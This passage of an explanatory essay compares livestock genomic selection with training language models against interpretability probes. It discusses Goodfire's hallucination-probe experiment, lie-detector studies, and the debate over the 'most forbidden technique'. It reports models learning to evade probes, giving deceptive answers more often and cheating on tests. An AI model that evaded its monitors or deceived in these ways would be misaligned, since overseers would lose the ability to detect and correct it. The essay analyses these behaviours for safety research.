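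The researchers also tried ordinary supervised training, in a single run, on the data used to fit the reward probes. The resulting model hallucinated 39% less with the probes running, but on its own it hallucinated as often as before. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's own written grades as the reward, and the model hallucinated more. Gemma's grades were a poor guide to which attempts were good. When the researchers used the probes to choose among 256 attempts by the original model, the chosen attempts dealt properly with 34% of the caught claims, compared with 22% when they used Gemma's grades and 17% for a single attempt.

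The probes and the final evaluation both rely on Gemini, so a flaw in its judgments could affect both. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of wrong correction, the probes will have learned to accept it too, training will have rewarded it, and the evaluation will have counted it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand to guard against this.

### True claims that the model stopped defending

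The probes flag a true claim about once per answer, and the model should keep these claims. The original Gemma kept 29% to 43% of them, depending on the run. After training, the model kept none in any of the three runs.

The reward explains this well, because the reward probes had learned only from responses to false claims and the rules gave no reward for keeping a claim. Pig breeders had a similar problem when their score left out sow survival. The damage here is small because the probes seldom flag true claims, and the 58% already accounts for it. But the system repaired only about 3.1 false claims per answer. If it had more than about three false alarms per answer, its responses would directly damage more claims than they repaired.

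The insertions derailed about 3% of answers. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model made one valid correction. It then wrote that it knew of no such case, but kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written for the rest of the answer.

The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks, with the largest drop, two points, on a test of general knowledge. These results are weak evidence, though, because the original Gemma scored 23 on a mathematics test in the researchers' set-up, compared with the 84 Google had published. The researchers suggest that differences in prompting and answer extraction may explain the gap.

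### Old probes on the trained model

All four probes were fitted to the original Gemma's activations but tested on the trained model's. Breeders do much the same when they apply old marker weights to a new generation, and doing so made the scores of Hy-Line's hens clearly less accurate.

The probes that find false claims worked almost equally well on both models. They caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's, with 1.2 and 1.3 false alarms per answer. The researchers used the same 70% threshold for both models, so the comparison would have revealed a general fall in the scores, which an AUC can miss. But the reward did not include these probes' scores, so the result mainly shows that the changes to the model during training had not made the probes much less accurate.

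The researchers used the probes that did supply the reward to choose among the trained model's 32 attempts. The probes read either the trained model's own activations or those of the frozen copy. Either way, the chosen attempts dealt properly with about 55% of the caught claims, and the difference was less than one percentage point in each of the three runs. A developer can therefore discard the frozen copy after training, which halves the memory needed. However, this comparison isn't a very sensitive test of the probes, because a single attempt succeeded 52% of the time. Even a probe that had lost most of its accuracy might have lowered the rate by only a few points.

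The trained model also stayed much closer to its original than a hen does to her parents. A hen inherits a new combination of her parents' DNA, but Goodfire's training only slightly adjusted existing weights. The average KL divergence per token between the two models' predictions was between 0.013 and 0.019, roughly equivalent to changing a 50:50 choice between two words to about 60:40. The training penalized KL divergence from a reference model, but Goodfire replaced that reference with the current model after 192 steps, so the model could drift further from the original in the second half of the run.

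Probes do not always remain this accurate during reinforcement learning. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, found that a model's internal representations drift during training whether or not the reward includes a probe penalty. The review *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that in one coding task, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while a probe newly fitted to the task reached 1.00. Goodfire calls its transfer result "only a first data point".

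### Goodfire's principle of not fighting gradient descent

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath, explains why the company expected the method to work. McGrath wants developers to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example, which he compares to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering. His main rule is not to fight gradient descent, meaning that training should not push against what the model is learning from the data.

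In his example, a model trains on text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate, and the developer wants it to learn only the arithmetic. The developer could delete the part of each update that points toward pirate talk. But training on the text still rewards pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it.

McGrath acknowledges that when a developer sends the gradient through a probe to remove a behaviour, the probe loses effectiveness while the behaviour remains. He writes that "naive implementations do suffer from exactly this problem". Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, measured this loss of effectiveness in their harmfulness experiment. McGrath thinks that using the probe as a reward and running it on a frozen copy of the model avoids the problem.

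Some critics still want to reserve interpretability for checking models after training. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objects that optimization pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that studying such training is a normal area of safety research, but leaves open whether using these methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm. McGrath proposes training with tools that need few resources and testing with different ones that need more. He concedes that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent things may fail together.

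### Why evasion may have been unattractive here

Goodfire's model had little to gain from evading the probes. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth. In Goodfire's experiment, a false correction that the probe missed earned no more than a true one, and a model that didn't know the right answer could retract the claim for a reward of up to about 0.62. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* gives this as the likely reason for the good result, since a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. It contrasts this with an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, in which models were rewarded for the very behaviour the probe was meant to detect and learned to evade the probe.

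The model still had some incentive to bluff, because a made-up correction that the probe scored at 0.8 would have received a higher reward than any retraction, and the penalty λ pushed the model toward corrections. In the final test, the system fixed 22% of the caught claims, soundly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. These failures may come from ignorance, but a model that doesn't know the answer is hard to distinguish from one that has learned what a convincing correction looks like.

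A longer run might also have ended differently, as the researchers acknowledge. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* criticizes *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which also put probes in the reward, for the same reason. The critique argues that reinforcement learning can reach the same evasive solutions as a gradient through the probe, only more slowly, and that published runs are too short to rule this out. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses, training may find and reinforce it. A commenter replies that the reward changes what the model writes but gives it no reason to change its activations while writing the same text. The commenter is clearly right about activations when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, but misleading text could still earn a reward.

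Goodfire's 360 training steps each used 32,768 attempts, or about 12 million in all, compared with 150,000 answers in Cundy and Gleave's reinforcement learning. If one attempt in 10,000 fooled the probe, the model would have produced about 1,200 that did. But it had fewer chances to build on them than Cundy and Gleave's models did, because it wrote new attempts only about every four steps. That gave it roughly 90 rounds, compared with about 290 for their models.

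There is little outside evidence. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* mentions one reproduction, which Goodfire did itself to present Silico, its platform for training models. The company has a commercial interest in the result. It raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion when it announced its plan to guide training with interpretability, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. It advertises on its homepage, *Understand and debug your AI model*, that it cut hallucinations by 58% "by using interpretability to guide model training". By the paper's own figures, the original model with the probes attached already achieved more than half of that reduction.

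Results on other tasks vary. The same review describes a coding experiment by ariaw and colleagues in which a penalty based on a probe that was only about 80% accurate stopped a model from cheating on its tests in every run, though a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a failure in robotics. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to score the possible actions of a robot-control model. Choosing the highest-scoring actions raised the internal reward well above that of random choices, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, the same as with random choices. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four trials are very few. The features had looked informative beforehand, since they tracked the phases of the task and were associated with success.

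## What the seven cases share and where breeding misleads

Four of the cases come from breeding and three from AI training. In each, people fitted a formula to internal readings and used it to decide which animals or answers to favour. The toxicity study has two rows in the table because only one of its experiments sent a gradient through the probe.

| Case | What the formula scores | Does the formula stay fixed? | Where new variation comes from | Can the search use its gradient? | Does another reward favour the bad outcome? | How often new ground truth arrives |
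|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young dairy bulls | A calf's markers | No, breeders re-estimate it | Mating and recombination | No | No | Years later, when daughters give milk |
| Hens scored with old weights | A chick's markers | Yes, for five generations | Mating and recombination | No | No | Never, unless the breeder retrains |
| Smithfield's pigs | Markers, pedigree and records | Weights change often, heritabilities seldom | Mating and recombination | No | Yes, faster growth | Often for growth, less for fitness |
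| Pampered cows and the Nordic Red deletion | Markers, pedigree and milk records | No, breeders re-estimate it | Owners' choices, mutation | No | Yes, the price of a top cow and extra milk | Every lactation, but owners can inflate it |
| Toxicity probe choosing answers | Activations | Yes | Five answers per prompt, written once | No | No | Never during training |
| Toxicity probe in the loss | Activations of the model in training | Yes | Changes to the network's weights | Yes | Yes, predicting toxic comments | Never during training |
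| Lie detector | Activations of a frozen copy | Yes | Fresh answers with GRPO, none with DPO | No | Yes, a missed lie earns twice as much as the truth | Once, before training |
| Hallucination probes | Activations of a frozen copy | Yes | 32 attempts per flagged claim | No | Slightly, a good bluff can beat a retraction | Once, before training |

The column on rival rewards comes closest to separating the disappointing cases from the harmful ones. Nothing favoured bad bulls or bad hens, and breeders still made progress, though less than the scores had predicted. Where something did favour the bad outcome, that outcome could become more common. The Nordic Red deletion spread to about a third of Finnish red cattle, and one model trained with a weak lie detector went from giving deceptive answers on 22% of prompts to 93%. Eight rows are too few to prove a rule, though, and the toxicity probe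 in the loss fits this pattern badly. Its training data rewarded toxic text directly, yet the probe penalty did little harm or good.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the kind of shortfall seen in the bulls isn't Goodhart's law at all. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but it doesn't become a worse one when a coach selects on it, because taller players are better on average even among the very tall. The same is true of bulls' scores if the model has shrunk them correctly. If we accept this, each of the seven cases has an imperfect proxy, but no single mechanism breaks the proxy in all of them.

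Only one row has a yes in the gradient column, and it is not a breeding case. Critics of training on internals worry mostly about that case.

### Why breeding might be a bad guide

The best-known objection comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," meaning that a developer who optimizes against a detector of bad thoughts gets a mixture of better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

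In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on what an interpretability technique shows about how the model produced it. Developers use the technique to find out when a model is misbehaving, and training on it would teach the model to defeat it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the rule in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

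Even if the marker score becomes useless, a breeder can eventually learn how good the bulls were by measuring their daughters' milk. An AI developer has less to fall back on if training against a probe for a property such as dishonesty makes the probe useless, because it may be one of the few ways to detect that property.

Some of Yudkowsky's argument does apply to cattle. Suppose that 2 calves in 100 have a genetic disease that a laboratory test can detect, and 2 others have one that it can't. If the breeder discards the calves that test positive, 2 of the remaining 98 are sick. All of the remaining disease is undetectable, but undetectable disease is hardly more common than before. It would spread only if something else favoured it, as extra milk favoured the Nordic Red deletion.

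*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* bases its objection on this kind of culling. The detector removes the bad behaviours it catches, training for better performance produces new ones, and this repeats until the bad behaviours have evolved to evade the detector. The post therefore proposes that companies run their evaluations on an older version of the model not trained this way, and make that version as available as the new one. The older version would resemble the unselected control line that the Smithfield pig study lacked.

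But a network, unlike a genome, can also keep a penalized concept by representing it differently. A calf can raise its score only by carrying the alleles that the formula weights, and it cannot carry the same harmful allele in a form that the chip reads as harmless. In a network, an activation's meaning depends on the weights that produce it and the weights that use it, and training can change both. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to interpretability research, describes a hypothetical network of three neurons that represents "cat" by the activations 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If training penalizes that combination while still rewarding good predictions of text about cats, the network can come to represent cats by a different combination, which avoids the penalty and works as well as before.

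### A toy example with two activations

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show that selection and a gradient can lower the same probe's score by the same amount but have very different effects on the model.

Suppose a language model has two activations, x₁ and x₂, that vary independently across answers, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Harmless answers average 0 on both. Toxic answers average 1 on x₁ and 0.1 on x₂, so the concept direction, the difference between the toxic and harmless averages, is δ = (1, 0.1).

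Each activation separates the groups by one standard deviation, so they are equally informative. Because x₂ varies so little, though, the best linear probe has to give it ten times the weight. With Σ for the matrix of variances, the probe's weights are

w = Σ⁻¹δ = (1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10)

Toxic answers then score 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 on average, and harmless ones score 0. The trainer wants to lower the toxic answers' average to 0.

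One way is to select. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to several traits at once in 1979:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in the traits' averages, G holds their genetic variances and covariances, and β measures how strongly selection favours each trait. In the example, Σ takes the place of G. A trainer who selects for low scores favours low values of the two activations in proportion to w, so the averages move along

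Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ

The probe gives x₂ a large weight because x₂ varies little, but selection can't move x₂ very far for the same reason, so the variances cancel. To lower the average score by 2, selection shifts the average toxic answer by (−1, −0.1), which takes it exactly to the average of the harmless ones. In the simplest version, the trainer does this by keeping about the lowest-scoring fifth of the toxic answers and teaching the model to write answers like those.

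The other way is to send the gradient through the probe. The score is x₁ + 10x₂, so its gradient with respect to the activations is w = (1, 10), and moving against w lowers the score fastest. Since w·w = 101, lowering the score by 2 takes a shift of −(2/101)w, or about (−0.02, −0.2).

So x₁ moves by 1 under selection and by 0.02 under the gradient. If x₁ is what makes the text toxic, selection has removed the toxicity and the gradient has left 98% of it.

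After the gradient step, the old probe's AUC falls from 0.84 to 0.5, so it no longer separates toxic from harmless answers. But the toxic answers now average 0.98 on x₁ and −0.10 on x₂, so they still differ from harmless ones by about a standard deviation on each, and a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.84 again. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment, a new probe also did far better than the original after training.

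### What the example assumes

Whether the gradient helped depends on which activation affects the text. If x₂ caused the toxicity and x₁ was only correlated with it, the gradient would have been very effective. A linear probe doesn't show which activation is causal, just as a marker's weight doesn't show whether the marker is causal.

The example also assumes that the trained model inherits the selected answers' whole advantage in both activations. If it inherited only half of each advantage, selection would take more rounds but move in the same direction. If it inherited only the advantage in x₂, selection would not change x₁.

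Real gradient training is less direct than the example too, because it changes the network's activations only through its weights. Many optimizers also rescale the step for each weight. If both activations moved by the same amount as a result, x₁ would move by 0.18, which is five and a half times less than under selection.

Finally, researchers who fit probes often penalize large weights. A probe with weights (1, 1) would be less accurate, but selection would then move x₁ only about twice as far as the gradient does for the same change in score. The factor of fifty therefore depends on the numbers chosen, but if the activations vary independently, selection always moves the most variable activation at least as far as the gradient does.

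### Why a reward resembles selection

The simplest update in reinforcement learning, (R − b)∇log π(y), uses the probe's score only inside the reward R. Since ∇log π(y) averages zero over the model's own answers, the average update equals

Cov(R, ∇log π(y))

This is the covariance between an answer's reward and the change to the network that would make the answer more likely. The geneticists Alan Robertson and George Price found that selection has the same form. If offspring resemble their parents, a trait's average changes by its covariance with relative fitness. Neither process can act on a difference that does not appear among the candidates, because that difference has no covariance with anything. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, *The Obfuscation Atlas* formally proves that such training puts no direct pressure on a model to write the same text with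 different activations.

Both processes also need the candidates to differ in score, a spread that the breeder's equation represents as σ. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe on a frozen model to reward a generator of training tasks, points out that a probe that does well on held-out examples can still be useless as a reward. If it gives nearly the same score to everything the generator currently writes, training gets almost no signal.

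*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) draws on the comparison to defend using probes to compute rewards. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as cheating. Very few of the other 16 will be cheating that the probe missed, so training mostly reinforces honest attempts. If the gradient instead runs through the probe, the easiest way to avoid being flagged is to rotate the activations slightly, a much smaller change than rebuilding the circuits that produce the cheating.

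The defence works as long as honest attempts and undetected cheats get the same reward. Suppose 15 of the 16 unflagged attempts are honest and one is an undetected cheat. Equal rewards keep the ratio at 15 to 1. If cheating gets a higher reward, and the ratio shifts twofold in its favour each round, there will be 16 undetected cheats for every 15 honest attempts after four rounds. In the lie-detector experiments, GRPO had both fresh variation and a higher reward for undetected cheating, while DPO had only the higher reward.

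The source of variation also matters in the toy example. If the model's answers began to vary more in x₂, with a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.01, selection on the same probe would move the averages along (1, 1). Lowering the score by 2 would then move x₁ by only 0.18. Selection is gentler than the gradient because most of the variation it works on is in real toxicity, and that may not last.

### Loops that do not close

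Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, and he considers straightforward training of this kind almost certainly a very bad idea for them. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without the same problem. We feel bad when we believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is too far away to see or hear. So something innate must be reading our beliefs and turning them into reward.

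In his account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs improve through predicting the world, while reward changes desires, which he models as a score for each thought or plan. A reward based on beliefs can therefore change what a person wants without directly altering those beliefs. "The loop doesn't close", he writes, so no gradient makes the reading of beliefs less reliable.

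In February 2026 he added a correction. Suppose a reward includes a penalty from a deception probe, and the system has two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the probe. If the undetected plan did not exist, no gradient would create it. But if the system tried it by chance, training would make it more frequent, and a plan that partly avoided the probe could be a first step toward one that avoided it completely. The Nordic Red deletion spread in much the same way after arising by chance.

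Byrnes still considers his version less obviously doomed, because reward cannot directly reshape what the system has learned on the belief side. Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. Commenters on his post suggest using a probe to update only the parts of a network that hold its desires, but nobody knows whether such parts exist or whether training could create them without making the model worse.

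Running the probe on a frozen copy achieves some of this more simply, because training cannot change the activations the probe reads. In a comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, its author ranks the methods from worst to best: sending the gradient through the probe, using the probe as a reward, running it on a frozen copy, and separating beliefs from values as Byrnes describes.

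Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe missed, and their results show how much a frozen copy might help. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that about 30% of the evasion remained when they ran identical texts through the original and the trained model. That part must have come from changed activations, which a probe on a frozen copy would not have rewarded. The other 70% or so came from changes in what the models wrote, which a frozen copy does not prevent. The same review reports that scoring each word separately made probes vulnerable, while attention-based probes and probes that took the highest score in a text resisted evasion.

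### Is gradient descent an adversary?

Gradient descent lowers the loss that the developer wrote, so it is not the agent with different goals that Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form requires. If the loss includes a probe's score and moving x₂ is the easiest way to lower the loss, the optimizer will move x₂. This is the causal form, because the developer has intervened on the metric without achieving the goal, as a breeder would by editing a marker that has no effect on milk.

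Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point in its guide, which describes a network that will "try" to "evade" a probe if it gets extra reward for using the concept the probe penalizes. The quotation marks are there because the process is more like synapses rearranging themselves than like a plan.

There is still a practical case for calling training an adversary. Training can run for thousands of steps, each of which may exploit whatever weakness in the probe is easiest to exploit at that point, and the result can look like the work of someone who studied the probe. A developer who wants to rely on the probe would have to plan for its weakest point either way.

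Gradient descent differs from an adversary, however, when an honest solution is easy. An adversary who wants the bad outcome would still look for a way around the probe. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2026 that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. The probe has to be very robust if a model can do well on a task only by breaking it, but if the developer leaves another good solution available, the probe only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn. Goodfire's model had such an alternative because it could retract claims, while nothing earned Cundy and Gleave's models as much reward as an undetected lie.

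Nanda also objects to treating internals as special. All training optimizes some proxy for what the developer wants, and most developers accept this when the proxy is the model's behaviour. He sees no reason in principle to rule out training on internals, and thinks experiments are needed to find out how much damage it does. He takes seriously the hope of keeping interpretability as a final test, but doubts that current tools are good enough for that.

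Keeping the detector for testing doesn't entirely avoid selection either, as a commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* explains. To use invented numbers, suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being aligned, a 40% chance of being misaligned and caught, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and missed. A company that discards every model it catches and starts again until one passes will end up with a misaligned model 10 times out of 60, or about 17% of the time. Training on the detector would be better only if it made a misaligned model less likely than that. The comparison is useful because it sets one kind of selection against another, but nobody can measure the chance of an undetected misaligned model.

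The definition would apply to a network that had goals of its own and knew about the probe. Yudkowsky is writing about such systems, and *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* concedes that its argument about the 32 attempts probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe. None of the seven cases tested such a system, and the only adversaries in them were cattle owners.

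Adversaries may not introduce any new way for a proxy to fail. In a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim writes that every failure involving several agents is one that a single agent could also have, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Whether there is an adversary still affects which remedies work. An easy honest solution keeps an optimizer from searching for ways around the probe, but a network with its own goals might take that solution during training and behave differently afterwards.

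### Retraining a score and retraining a probe

Breeders can re-estimate their weights from new records as often as they like without making the next generation's DNA harder to read. Retraining a probe in the same way could be dangerous when the model is trained on gradients through that probe, because the model's internals could become harder to read.

In the toy example, the refitted probe has weights of about (0.98, −9.8). The sign on x₂ has flipped because toxic answers now have a lower x₂ than harmless ones. A second gradient step would push x₂ back up and again lower x₁ by about 2%. If the trainer refits the probe after every step, x₂ keeps swinging back and forth while x₁ slowly falls, losing half of its original gap after about 35 rounds. Constant refitting does eventually remove the toxicity, because a shift in x₂ lowers the probe's score only until the next refit. This fits Libon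 and colleagues' success with refitted probes.

But the toy network has only two activations and can represent toxicity only as a shift in their averages. A real network has thousands of activations and can combine them in ways that no linear probe detects. Nanda is more worried about developers who retrain a probe regularly, say every 100 steps, than about those who train against a fixed one. A fixed probe may stop working, but a new one fitted after training will probably still find the concept. Regular retraining may leave the model with no representation that a probe can easily detect. He adds that retraining would, unfortunately, probably make the method more effective, which would tempt developers to do it.

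The evidence so far is mostly reassuring, but the models were small. Even after Libon and colleagues trained against refitted probes, new linear probes worked almost as well as before. Some critics expect rewards to do more lasting damage than gradients, because a way around the probe that a model finds by trial and error might work against many probes. In the cheating experiment by Fel and colleagues, refitted probes did equally well after training with rewards and with gradients. With rewards, refitting probes during training may achieve little. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that periodically retraining the probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas* had no substantial effect on how often the models ended up honest.

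When breeders retrain their prediction models, they also add new measurements of the trait, whereas the AI researchers refitted their probes on old labelled texts. This is probably why refitting did not help Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose models had begun to produce new kinds of lies.

A developer could also keep a measure out of training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* treats this as the actual red line, allowing developers to train on any proxy, including a probe, if other measures uncorrelated with it remain available to check the result. It is hard to ensure that measures are uncorrelated, because training on one may make another unreliable too, or both may have the same blind spots from the start. Breeders have always had a separate measure in their milk records, which were unreliable only where owners had a reason to inflate them.

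### Selective breeding and genetic engineering

In his February 2026 essay, Tom McGrath of Goodfire likens current AI training to selective breeding and his company's approach to genetic engineering. He describes current training as guesswork, in which developers choose the data, train, evaluate, adjust and train again. A breeder works similarly, picking parents and waiting for the offspring.

The comparison with breeding holds in at least one respect, because each training example teaches many things that happen to occur together, much as selection on one marker brings along the DNA around it. When McGrath analysed the update from his pirate text, he found that it strengthened encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So", along with arithmetic and pirate talk. He wants to split each update into labelled components and let the developer, or a language model working from written principles,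 choose which to apply.

Genetic engineering depends on knowing the causal variants, however, and Goodfire would need equivalent knowledge of a network's components. A component labelled "pirate talk" might only be correlated with pirate talk, and removing it would then do as little as editing a marker. McGrath acknowledges that interpretability needs much more work before it can support his plan, and that the meaning of a network's components can drift during training, leaving the tools outdated. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* recognises that choosing among the components of an update is structurally different from penalising bad thoughts, but its author does not know whether the difference matters.

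Comparing ordinary training to breeding is also doubtful. Most training uses gradients to adjust the weights directly, whereas a breeder must wait for a useful variation to turn up. Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding, because it can only strengthen what the model has already tried. Goodfire's hallucination experiment, the company's best-known result for training with interpretability, used reinforcement learning, so it worked more like selective breeding than genetic engineering.
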